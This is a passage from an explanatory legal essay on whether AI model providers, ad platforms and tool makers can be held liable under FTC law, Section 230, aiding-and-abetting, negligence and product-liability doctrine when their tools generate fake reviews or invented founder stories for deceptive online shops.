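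The remaining situation, which matters most to general model providers, involves ordinary products. A company may be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use what it supplies to break Section 5. The precedent, *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), closely resembles the modern ghost store. The original Waltham company of Massachusetts had made watches and clocks for about a century. A new company that made nothing bought the name and licensed it to David Singer to put on clocks imported from West Germany. Singer used the old firm's history as a false identity, recruiting distributors with advertisements for a "famous 109-year firm" that had no real connection to the clocks.

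The new Waltham company collected a royalty of fifty cents a clock, with a minimum of $50,000 a year. It pointed out that the licence required Singer to submit all advertising for its approval. But Muriel Singer testified that when the couple sent in advertisements and heard nothing, they went ahead. Waltham's officers had received many complaints, and they cancelled the licence only after the FTC brought its case. Judge Duffy held that they "could not sit back and ignore the complaints".

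A chatbot's provider doesn't lend its users a famous name, take a royalty on each cap or have a contractual right to approve their adverts. Knowing in general that some users cheat would not be enough to make it liable. But a regulator might send the provider the retirement scripts for George's, Henry's and Walter's Caps and identify the account that generated them. If the provider confirmed the match and let the account continue for months, Waltham Watch would become an uncomfortable precedent. The precedent would be stronger still against the operator of the founder generator. If its own adverts promise shops "a founder customers will trust", they are evidence that it knows what the founders are for.

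The harder cases fall between a specific complaint and general awareness, and the authorities treat them inconsistently. Ferguson's dissent begins with the standard "knows, or has reason to know" but ends by requiring the government to show that the defendant knew. It also quotes with approval a 1999 FTC statement in the Shell Oil case, under which the originator of a misleading claim is liable if it has reason to expect that consumers "may possibly be deceived". That standard is much easier to meet, but it applies to companies that pass on their own misleading claims. In its 2025 order, the Commission settled on actual or constructive knowledge, meaning what a company knew or ought to have realised from the information it had.

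Rytr had the records of 39,200 reviews for replica goods. Anyone who read them would have suspected fraud, because no honest shopper reviews 1,200 handbags and watches a day. The FTC never alleged that anyone at Rytr had read them. Waltham Watch does not require a supplier to look for fraud, since the company in that case received complaints. A provider that checks its users' accounts may therefore learn of fraud that a less careful competitor will miss. This gives the provider some reason to act on what it finds, but it also gives the competitor a bad reason to avoid checking.

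### Was the original complaint sound?

The best argument for the complaint is that a tool that invents details mainly benefits people who post fake reviews. Honest reviewers have to delete every invented detail, and they would lose little if a dedicated review generator closed, because any general assistant can tidy up their wording. In comments on the settlement, Consumer Reports (2024) argued that fake reviews persist because violators, including platforms that tolerate or facilitate the abuse, suffer too few consequences. Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed that the tool needed very little from its user, sometimes only a product's name, and warned that fake reviews reward dishonest businesses and hurt honest ones.

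The law also gives some support for acting early. The statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, and Judge Kalodner wrote in Regina that stopping deception at its start is in the public interest. Fake reviews don't show which software wrote them, so they are difficult to trace back to Rytr.

This would have been difficult but not impossible, and the FTC had unusually good material to work with. Rytr's records named particular services in particular cities, so the agency could have compared the drafts with what appeared on review sites. One match would have answered the strongest objection in both dissents. Without one, the agency was asking for a ban on a product that had honest uses, and was assuming that the obvious inference about heavy users was true. Holyoak was also right that settlements of this sort influence companies that had no part in them. Because fighting would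 cost more, a small company may accept a ban on a feature it has already dropped, and other companies then treat the settlement as if it were law.

The reversal was therefore probably right about this complaint. But the Commission went further than it needed to when it treated the existence of a legitimate use as enough to defeat the claim of inherent deception. Its account of the benefits was as hypothetical as the original account of the harm. It criticised the 2024 majority for offering no empirical evidence that the tool lacked honest uses, but cited no evidence of how many people used it honestly. The comparison with pencils also omits the most important fact about Rytr, which is that it supplies details such as the two years of satisfied roofing work.

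### The rules on reviews and impersonation

The FTC can also write rules that define unfair or deceptive practices. About five weeks before the Rytr complaint, it issued a rule on fake reviews, including those generated by AI, as MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* noted. The rule took effect too late to apply to the conduct in the complaint. It forbids businesses to write, create or sell reviews or testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product, and to buy such reviews for their own goods. It plainly covers a seller who asks a chatbot for twenty reviews from invented cap buyers and posts them.

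It is less clear whether the maker of the tool "creates" or "sells" those twenty reviews. A company that delivers finished fake reviews to order surely does, whether people or software write them. Selling subscriptions to a general assistant looks more like supplying a tool. This is the dispute over Regina in different words. In 2025 the Commission took the view that Rytr did not itself create deceptive material, which suggests it would now say that the maker of a general assistant does not create or sell the reviews.

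The rule matters because the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, but it can seek civil penalties from anyone who knowingly breaks one of its rules, up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. Twenty fake testimonials could lead to penalties of more than $1 million. Enforcement has been light so far. On the day it withdrew the Rytr ban, the FTC announced ten warning letters about possible violations. According to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025), the agency did not name the recipients. The template letter gave the example of a business that rewarded employees for collecting five-star reviews from friends and family. By then the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule only once, in a case against Growth Cave that mainly concerned false claims about earnings.

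The Impersonation Rule of 2024 forbids posing as a government body or a business. It applies more clearly to the copycats of Mecca and Deanna Newman's jewellery shop than to George's Caps, which invented a craftsman instead of copying a real business.

The FTC's 2022 draft of its impersonation rule also made it a violation to provide the means and instrumentalities for impersonation, and did not require that the provider know about it. Commenters objected that this would make unwitting providers strictly liable, and the agency dropped the clause from the final rule. In March 2024 it proposed a narrower version, covering only suppliers that knew or had reason to know that someone would use their goods or services for impersonation. Ferguson, whose dissent recounts this history, still described it as a proposal that September, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted it since. If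 it does, a model provider could face civil penalties for continuing to serve an account after a credible warning that the account was being used to clone a shop.

### Getting money back

Rules also help the FTC return money to buyers. For decades it relied on the FTC Act's injunction provision when it asked federal courts to make defendants repay consumers. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision does not allow courts to order repayment. The agency can still sue for refunds when a company has broken one of its rules. If the company has broken only Section 5, the FTC must first win an administrative case, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

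On the cap shop's page, therefore, the invented testimonials break a rule but the invented craftsman probably does not, even though he is the bigger lie and the reason people buy. This may not matter much in a case against the seller, because a fake retirement is hard to describe as an honest mistake. It matters more in a case against a tool operator, which could argue that the law on means and instrumentalities was too unsettled for any reasonable person to know.

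A company can agree to pay money as part of a settlement. DoNotPay, another target of Operation AI Comply, sold what it called a robot lawyer and agreed to pay $193,000.

### Companies that lied about their own AI

DoNotPay's case and the three others announced with Rytr's were much more conventional, and all five commissioners voted for them. Later cases of the same kind were also conventional, and news coverage easily confuses them with Rytr's because several involve online shops. In the storefront cases, the defendants deceived people who wanted to own a shop by selling them one, or the software to run one, with false promises about what it would earn.

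Ecommerce Empire Builders charged almost $2,000 for training and as much as $35,000 for a ready-made "AI-powered" store, and its adverts said that clients could make $10,000 a month. According to the FTC, the company and its owner accepted a court order in May 2025 that bans them from selling business opportunities and requires them to hand over assets for refunds. FBA Machine guaranteed income from storefronts that supposedly used AI to help set prices, and the FTC put its customers' losses at more than $15.9 million. The company's settlement included a $15.7 million judgment, which the agency partly suspended because the defendants could not pay it all (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). Air AI used unsupported earnings claims and false refund guarantees to sell AI products to small businesses, and its proposed order includes an $18 million judgment.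 The FTC could seek money in these cases because a separate rule governs the sale of business opportunities.

These companies deceived their own customers about their own products, so the FTC did not need to argue that they had helped others deceive. It made no legal difference that the product was AI. A model provider could be liable on the same basis if it advertised that its system refused to write fake testimonials and the system wrote them readily. The false claim about its safeguards could be deceptive, but it would not make the provider liable for the testimonials.

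### The policy statement proposed in July 2026

In December 2025 President Trump directed the FTC to explain how the law it enforces applies to state rules that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC responded with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the two commissioners approved for public comment on 1 July. The FTC argues there that people reasonably expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers the system towards another goal, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. Inaccurate output is not a violation in itself. A company can avoid the problem by clearly telling users what its system puts first, but the disclosure can't be in fine print or buried in the terms of service.

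This theory protects the user, and the cap seller got exactly the fiction they asked for. The statement does not cover users who deceive someone else, and it does not change the three situations in the Rytr order. It may still affect how providers design safeguards. A chatbot that openly declines to write fake testimonials misleads nobody, but one that quietly weakens the text while appearing to help might be a problem under the proposal. A provider that wants to intervene should say so where users will see it.

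Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and on 19 August DiResta still described the statement as proposed. There is no sign that the Commission has finalised it. Even a final version would only explain the agency's view and would not bind courts as a statute does. Its most disputed part is the claim that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC objected that only Congress could do that, and that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state law that protects consumers.

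### State law

The states' ordinary consumer protection laws remain in force whether or not that argument succeeds. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) points out that Section 5 does not expressly override any state law, and that state bans on deceptive practices are valid unless they conflict with federal law so severely that both cannot stand. Every state has such a ban. State attorneys general enforce these bans without needing the FTC's permission, as Rhode Island is doing in its suit against Meta. Most of these laws also let buyers sue. Section 5 does not, so plaintiffs like those in Bouck v. Meta have to rely on other law.

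States differ in how they treat a company that helps a deceptive seller. North Dakota's consumer fraud law makes it unlawful to assist or support someone while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are breaking it. The FTC's reversal in Rytr would be no defence under that law. The records of 39,200 replica reviews would also put the company at greater legal risk than under Waltham Watch if it had deliberately chosen not to look at them. An attorney general would still have to prove that a subscriber had used the reviews unlawfully.

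California's courts have been more cautious about holding helpers liable. In Emery v. Visa (2002), a plaintiff sued Visa over merchants who used its logo to promote illegal foreign lotteries. The court held that Visa was not liable under the state's unfair competition law because it had neither taken part in the promotions nor controlled them. A model provider would make the same argument, but its model would have written the deceptive text, whereas Visa did not write the lottery promotions.

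## Can a defrauded buyer sue the company whose model made the advert?

No American court appears to have ruled on a shopper's claim against a stand-alone model provider, so the suits against Meta are the closest guide. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss investors' fraud case against Meta because Meta, unlike Visa, had allegedly written some of the deceptive text itself, through its AI tools. The investors lost in June on a point of securities law.

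### What Section 230 protects

Meta's main defence in these suits is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's libellous message, because Prodigy removed some other offensive posts. A publisher can be liable for material it passes on carelessly, whereas a distributor such as a bookshop is usually liable only if it knew or had reason to know the material was unlawful. The ruling gave online services a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, under which a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

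The closest case to the cap buyer's is *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Anastasia Groschen bought a toy for her toddler from a Facebook advert and received something that looked completely different. Christopher Calise paid for a car engine assembly kit that never arrived. Neither could get a refund from the seller, so they sued Meta. They alleged that Meta courted advertisers in China despite knowing that nearly 30% of their ads broke at least one of its ad policies.

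To use Section 230, a company must show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else provided the information. Nobody disputed that Meta provides such a service. The court decides whether a claim treats the company as a publisher by looking at the legal duty behind it. Section 230 does not apply if the duty comes from something other than publishing, such as a promise, but it does apply if the company could meet the duty only by monitoring what other people post. Groschen and Calise's negligence, unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims failed because Meta would have had to vet its advertisers' ads to avoid liability. Their contract claims survived because Meta's terms of service arguably promised to act against scams.

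In September 2025 the trial court let the contract claims against Meta proceed but permanently dismissed a claim that Meta had negligently failed to warn users, as Atkins (2025) reported in *Meta Can't Ditch Revived Contract Fight Over Scam Ads*. Meta's terms say that it will "take appropriate action" against harmful conduct. Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes widely on Section 230, doubts that this is a promise. In *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, he warns that every self-service ad platform will carry some fraud, so the ruling could make platforms liable for all of it. Meta has taken the question to the Ninth Circuit, where it argues that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Consumer groups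 replied in a brief that Meta breaks its commitment when it knowingly facilitates scam ads, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026).

A contract claim against a model provider would rarely help the cap buyer, because the seller agreed to the chatbot's terms and the buyer may never have used the chatbot.

### When a company becomes a co-creator

Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that somebody else provided. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so one advert can have two providers. In *Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. It required users to disclose their sex, sexual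 orientation and whether they would bring children, and it offered them a limited set of answers. This made the site a co-developer of the allegedly discriminatory profiles. The court contrasted it with a dating site that asks for similar details, which provides only a neutral tool when a user enters lies about somebody else.

Only a contribution to the advert's illegality counts. A tool that picks a typeface for the cap shop helps make the advert but adds nothing false, whereas a tool that adds that George learned the trade from his grandfather has written part of the deception.

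Courts usually treat recommendation systems as neutral. In *Dyroff* (2019), a website's algorithm steered a man towards a post by a drug dealer, who sold him what the man believed was heroin. The man died of fentanyl poisoning, and the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the site. The court followed *Dyroff* in *Calise*, reasoning that Meta solicited and assisted honest advertisers as well as dishonest ones.

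Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the *Calise* opinion, added a concurrence criticising the precedents behind it. Nelson thought Congress had meant to treat online services like bookshops, which can be liable for material they know to be unlawful. Courts have instead protected companies that know about unlawful content, and Nelson argued that this encourages wilful blindness when the content is profitable.

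### Bouck and Suddeth

On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California applied these precedents to two suits over Chinese penny stocks. In both, Facebook and Instagram adverts used the names and faces of real financial professionals to draw people into WhatsApp groups, where fraudsters promoted a share that their associates were waiting to sell.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* had bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, which fell from $7.90 to 15 cents in January 2025, and claimed losses of more than $300 million. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints much of the March ruling. The investors alleged that the scammers had used three of Meta's advertising tools. Flexible Format selects images and layouts, Dynamic Creative combines the pieces an advertiser supplies in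 different ways, and Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and alter pictures. In their complaint, the investors counted at least 86 versions of adverts featuring Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist who had nothing to do with the scheme.

Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta if its tools had generated some of the false statements. The ruling relied on a test by a Reuters journalist, who had told Advantage+ Creative to ask people whether they were interested in making 10% a week. The tool produced that question and added new copy offering people living paycheck to paycheck a steady weekly income from a "proven system". The journalist had not supplied that claim, which Seeborg said "was all Meta".

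John Suddeth, a Florida investment adviser, was the main plaintiff in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Scammers had used his identity to promote a stock. All the plaintiffs had been impersonated, and none had bought the shares. They alleged that the scammers uploaded the false material themselves and that Meta's systems then delivered it to the people most likely to respond. Judge Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" and held that Section 230 barred most of the claims.

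The two results differ because only the *Bouck* complaint alleged that Meta's AI had written part of the adverts. The schemes were otherwise much alike, and both complaints described Meta's advertising system. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so neither ruling established what Meta's tools had done. Seeborg let Suddeth amend the complaint, but the new version dropped the claims about the adverts. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, the plaintiffs now rely on impersonation inside encrypted WhatsApp chats. Meta calls that concession "fatal" and has asked for a final dismissal.

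A cap buyer's lawyer would therefore want to plead facts like those in *Bouck* against the ad platform. If the seller uploaded the whole retirement story and the platform only targeted the ad at people who like hats, the case resembles *Suddeth*. If the seller typed "flat caps, owner retiring" and the platform's tool added the detail about fifty years at the workbench, it resembles *Bouck*. But other courts need not follow Seeborg. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a federal judge in Baltimore held that Section 230 protected Meta in a suit over scam property ads.

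### What a company knows when software does the checking

The *Bouck* investors also needed a legal basis for holding Meta liable. Their main claim was aiding and abetting fraud, which in California requires that the helper knew the other person's conduct was wrongful and gave substantial assistance or encouragement.

Meta answered that it knew only that fraud in general occurred on its platforms. Seeborg agreed that general knowledge isn't enough, and that approving a fraudulent advert in routine review does not usually prove that the reviewer noticed the fraud. But these adverts were "facially ridiculous". One showed Subramanian, who works for Bank of America, promoting a group called "AI Investment" that promised returns of 30 to 40% a day. If it passed Meta's review, a jury could infer that Meta knew it was fraudulent. Meta objected that its review relies heavily on software. Seeborg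 replied that Meta had chosen to delegate the first check to a program and could not use that choice to claim ignorance. The ruling also suggested that Meta might have known earlier, when a scammer asked the AI tool for an advert combining a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits.

This is the most disputed part of the decision. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, complains that Seeborg dealt superficially with when a machine "knows" something. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that the ruling in effect allows general knowledge to count and penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none. Tushnet also points out a difficulty for the investors, who may have to prove that they reasonably relied on an advert they themselves treat as ridiculous.

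Tushnet is right about the incentive, but the records of an automated system can be better evidence of knowledge than Seeborg's argument required. The Reuters documents describe systems that estimate how likely an advertiser is to be a fraud. A plaintiff who obtained a 90% score for the account behind a particular advert would have much more specific evidence than the fact that the advert passed through a filter.

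Buyers from ghost stores face the opposite difficulty from the investors. Craftsmen do retire and hold closing-down sales, so a cap buyer can easily show that believing the advert was reasonable. But for the same reason, neither a human reviewer nor a program could detect from the advert alone that George does not exist. The buyer would need other evidence, such as complaints about the shop or three identical retirement stories under different names.

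### Negligence

Negligence does not require proof that the company knew of the fraud. In *Bouck*, Seeborg let the negligence claim proceed. He did not require the investors to show that they had a special relationship with Meta, because they alleged that Meta had done more than stand by. If Section 230 applies, however, a claim that a platform should have vetted its ads more carefully fails, as it did in *Calise*.

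Even without Section 230, the cap buyer would face the rule on pure economic loss. Under this rule, negligence law generally does not compensate people who lose money without any injury to a person or damage to property. Seeborg held that the rule did not apply because the contract between Meta and its users did not cover this conduct. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, thought this was wrong. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court applied the rule to local businesses that had lost income after a leak at a gas storage site, even though they had no contract with the defendant.

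Volokh's reading seems better. California makes exceptions to the economic loss rule where the defendant's dealings were closely aimed at the person who lost money, but a company that supplies a chatbot to millions of people isn't aiming at any particular cap buyer. Aiding and abetting fraud is the more promising claim because courts do not generally apply the rule to deliberate deception. Defect claims can fall outside Section 230 because they rest on a product designer's duty, but they also have trouble when the buyer has lost only money.

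### Why the investors lost, and why a cap is different

Meta won *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) at its second attempt, when Judge Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case on 11 June under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998. Congress passed the Act because investors were suing under state law to avoid the stricter rules it had set for securities class actions in 1995. The Act bars large class actions, generally those on behalf of more than fifty people, that allege deception under state law in connection with buying or selling a "covered security", which is broadly one listed on a national exchange.

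The investors argued that the adverts had only drawn them into chat groups and not mentioned the shares. Seeborg answered that if the adverts had mattered to their decision to buy, the statute applied, and if not, the adverts had not caused their losses. The investors had successfully argued in March that Meta helped to write the false statements, so their case was now about false statements that led people to buy shares.

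The dismissal left them free to sue under federal securities law, though Goldman suspects they won't, because such claims are hard to plead and harder to win against Facebook. On 17 July Judge William Orrick of the same court dismissed two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), which defended Meta, counts these among three consecutive victories. The investors in both suits have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

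None of this should stop a cap buyer from suing. A cap is not a security, so the 1998 statute would not apply to a state-law class action, even one brought by ten thousand of George's customers. The June order also restated the March reasoning on Section 230 and dismissed the case for a different reason. But the investors can no longer use that case to prove what the tools wrote.

### Forrest v. Meta and the missing records

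Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, may get further with his suit against Meta. Since 2019 scammers have used his likeness in thousands of Facebook adverts for bogus cryptocurrency investments. In 2024 a judge of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the suit on Section 230 grounds, finding a factual dispute over how far Meta's tools determine what an advert looks like.

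Forrest needs Meta's records to establish whether its tools helped to create the scam adverts, but many of those records no longer exist. On 10 August 2026 Judge P. Casey Pitts found that Meta could have kept data on the adverts' final form but had not done so, although Forrest's lawyers had put it on notice in 2019. According to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over 'gross negligence' in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026), the court will tell the jury to treat each missing record as an instance in which Meta's tools helped to create the scam advert. Meta may not argue that Forrest needed its data to prove the case, and it must pay his costs. *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026), an AFP story published by B360, reports that Pitts found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm. AFP expected a hearing on Meta's immunity by the end of the year.

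The jury instruction is a large advantage, but it may not settle the Section 230 question. A tool that cropped Forrest's photograph helped create the advert, but a court could still find that the scammer alone supplied everything false in it. Some of the adverts also date from before Meta offered generative AI to advertisers. If Pitts denies immunity, a binding answer from a higher court may take years, because the Ninth Circuit ruled on 10 August 2026 that companies usually cannot appeal a loss on Section 230 until the case ends (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*, 2026).

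The ruling also matters to model providers. A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A chatbot provider that routinely deletes conversations before anyone complains has probably done nothing wrong, but it will no longer have the prompt that produced George.

### Helping with a wrong after Taamneh and Cox

Two Supreme Court decisions have made it harder to hold online services liable for what their users do, independently of Section 230. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that makes people who aid and abet terrorism liable to its victims. The companies knew that the group used their services, but the Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong.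 The companies had treated the group like any other user, their algorithms had matched content to viewers regardless of what the content was, and nothing tied their services closely to the attack. The Court also weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff who can show only slight help needs stronger proof of a guilty mind.

*Taamneh* interpreted a federal statute, but the Court drew on the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, so judges can apply its reasoning to fraud. A chatbot's provider could argue in its defense that its service answers everyone alike. The comparison with Twitter is imperfect, because Twitter recommended what the terrorists had posted, while a chatbot writes the craftsman's story itself.

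The Court decided *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026, the day after *Bouck*. Sony and other copyright owners had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music, though an appeals court had ordered a new trial on the amount. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, limited contributory copyright liability to companies that induce infringement or supply a service tailored to it. Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that this seems to reject the rule appeals courts had used for over fifty years, under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept the older rule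 and read it more narrowly than the appeals court had.

If the *Cox* majority's test applied to fraud, a general model provider would almost always win, because it doesn't induce the fraud or tailor its model to it. Knowing about the fraud would no longer be enough to make the provider liable, so it could keep serving George's account after a detailed warning. But *Cox* concerns a federal copyright statute that doesn't mention contributory liability. California's rule on aiding and abetting fraud is state law, which the Supreme Court can't rewrite, and it expressly makes a person liable for knowingly giving substantial help. Ochoa predicts that defendants will try to extend *Cox* to trademark law. They will presumably cite it in fraud cases too, but a state court can reject the analogy. Sotomayor's approach is closer to existing fraud law than the majority's, because it keeps liability for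 a company that knows of a wrong and contributes to it.

Even under the majority's test, a company that sells a tool for inventing founders could be liable. Ochoa recounts *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), in which Kalem had filmed *Ben Hur* without permission and sold the film through middlemen. Kalem argued that others, not Kalem itself, had shown the film in public. The Supreme Court held it liable because it had advertised the film for that use and exhibition was the film's most conspicuous purpose. A company that markets its tool to shops by promising "a founder customers will trust" is in much the same position.

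A plaintiff without proof of actual knowledge may try to prove wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believed the wrong was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A provider that never checks its users' prompts doesn't meet that test, but a provider might if its staff suspect a group of accounts and then switch off the fraud filter that keeps flagging them.

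### Whose words are they?

*Bouck* is hard to reconcile with the FTC's view, three months earlier, that Rytr had not itself created deceptive material. Software produced the dog shampoo review and the Reuters advert in much the same way, by adding specific claims to a few typed words.

The outcomes can be reconciled. Under Section 230, a company that is responsible even "in part" for the content loses its immunity, but that alone does not make it liable. The FTC was deciding whether Rytr had itself broken the law. The *Bouck* adverts had also run and had allegedly cost people money, while the FTC's complaint identified no Rytr review that anyone had posted.

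The reasoning in the two decisions still conflicts, because the FTC cannot attribute generated words entirely to the customer if they are the toolmaker's own, as Seeborg held. Both decisions oversimplify. A toolmaker's contribution to the deception depends on how closely its tool is tied to a real sale. Everything Advantage+ Creative writes is meant to be an advert, and Rytr's review feature was closer to that than to a general chatbot.

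A toolmaker's liability depends heavily on whether a court calls it a creator or a contributor. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, write that a contributor is liable only for aiding and abetting, which requires knowledge. A creator may be directly liable, and some direct claims, such as false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, do not require intent. They think Seeborg could have denied immunity on the narrower ground that Meta materially contributed to the adverts. Their concern has some support in the June order, which repeatedly describes the false claims as Meta's own statements. The cap buyer gains little from the Lanham Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Lexmark* (2014) that deceived consumers cannot sue under it. A real cap maker who lost sales to George might be able to.

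### Where a stand-alone model provider stands

Meta allegedly wrote part of the adverts, checked them, delivered them and charged for them. The chatbot's provider only wrote the text.

This leaves the provider with a weaker claim to Section 230 protection but a stronger defence on everything else. Section 230 was written for companies that carry other people's words, and under *Bouck* the chatbot's words are at least partly the provider's. Baran and colleagues argue, to the contrary, that a generative tool should count as neutral because it depends on the user's input and works the same way whatever the user's purpose. Their argument is persuasive when the seller pastes in a finished story and asks for better grammar, but much less so when the model invents the story, because the false details then come from the model.

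Aiding and abetting doesn't require a company to have earned money from the fraud, but earnings help to show that it had a reason to ignore the fraud. A provider that takes no share of the cap sales has little such reason, which helps its defence on the merits.

Providers should worry most about Seeborg's suggestion that Meta might have learned of the fraud when the scammer typed the request. A provider could learn of fraud this way without running an advertising business. Most of the cap seller's requests would look innocent. But if the seller asks for forty customer reviews, each from a different person, for a shop that opens tomorrow, an honest explanation is unlikely because the shop has had no customers. Under Seeborg's approach, a jury might decide that the provider knew, even if only software read the request. *Taamneh* supports the opposite conclusion, because the provider treated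 this request like millions of others.

### What the cap buyer would have to prove

If a buyer of George's cap sues the chatbot's provider in California for aiding and abetting fraud, the buyer must first prove the seller's fraud: a statement that the seller knew to be false and meant buyers to rely on, reasonable reliance, and a loss. Federal courts require a plaintiff to set out fraud in detail, including who said what and when, so screenshots of the advert and the shop matter. The main advantage of suing a helper is that the buyer doesn't need to find the seller or bring them to court.

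The buyer must then identify the model, which may be the hardest step. ABC did not identify the model behind any of the shops it investigated. A complaint that names several AI companies on a guess would probably fail, because it must allege facts that make the claim against each defendant plausible. A watermark might help, as might a subpoena to the store builder for the seller's details, but a seller in Guangzhou is unlikely to hand over chat logs. Linking an advert to an ad platform's own tool is easier. The 86 versions of the Subramanian advert made it plausible that Meta's software was involved.

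If the provider invokes Section 230, the buyer needs the prompts as evidence that the model invented the false parts of the advert. The prompts, and any earlier warning about the account, could also help show whether the provider knew about the fraud. Without a warning or a prompt that revealed the fraud, the claim would probably fail.

The buyer has a better argument that the help was substantial, because the story sold the cap. The provider would answer that the seller could have written it in ten minutes. Under *Taamneh*, the more convincing that answer is, the more knowledge the buyer has to prove on the provider's part.

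California normally measures a defrauded buyer's loss as the price paid minus the value received. If a buyer paid $60 for a cap and similar caps sell for $15, the loss is $45, which is too little for anyone to sue over individually. Ten thousand such buyers would have lost $450,000 in total, which might support a class action if they had all read the same story. But AI tools can show each viewer a different version of an advert, and the provider would argue that the buyers did not all rely on the same lie.

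The ad platform is a more realistic defendant than the model's maker. It delivered the advert, took payment for it and received the complaints, and it may have written part of it. Rhode Island similarly alleges in a lawsuit that Meta helped to create scam ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). A private buyer's best evidence against either company would be a specific warning that the company received and ignored before the sale.

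## Does product liability cover money lost to a fake shop?

Product liability usually does not cover money lost to a fake shop. It makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, and American and European law mostly limit that harm to injured people and damaged property, which leaves out the loss of a buyer who pays $60 for a $15 cap.

Lawyers still try to use product liability against AI companies because it avoids the hardest parts of fraud and negligence claims. In its strict forms, a plaintiff has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, however careful the manufacturer was. A chatbot's provider could not defeat such a claim by showing that it didn't know about George.

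### Is a chatbot a product?

American product liability is mostly state law. Many states based theirs on section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that judges often adopt. Section 402A does not define a product, and its examples are physical things such as a car, a water heater and a chair.

The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google. The developer argued that the app was a service.

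American courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. Judge Anne Conway cited a case in which a mother unsuccessfully sued over a video game that she said inspired a player to stab her son. But another Florida court had allowed a product claim against Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit the plaintiff, because the complaint concerned how the app worked and not what it expressed. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia complained of defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not where she complained of ideas or expressions within it.

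Under that distinction, the cap buyer's natural complaint falls outside product liability, because George's face and life story did the deceiving. The buyer's lawyer would have to argue defective design instead, for example that the provider let a new account generate forty customer reviews without any check. Conway's reasoning gives this argument some support, because she accepted that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". But a lawyer can redescribe almost any harmful output as a failure to design a filter against it, so courts will have to limit that reasoning or give up the distinction.

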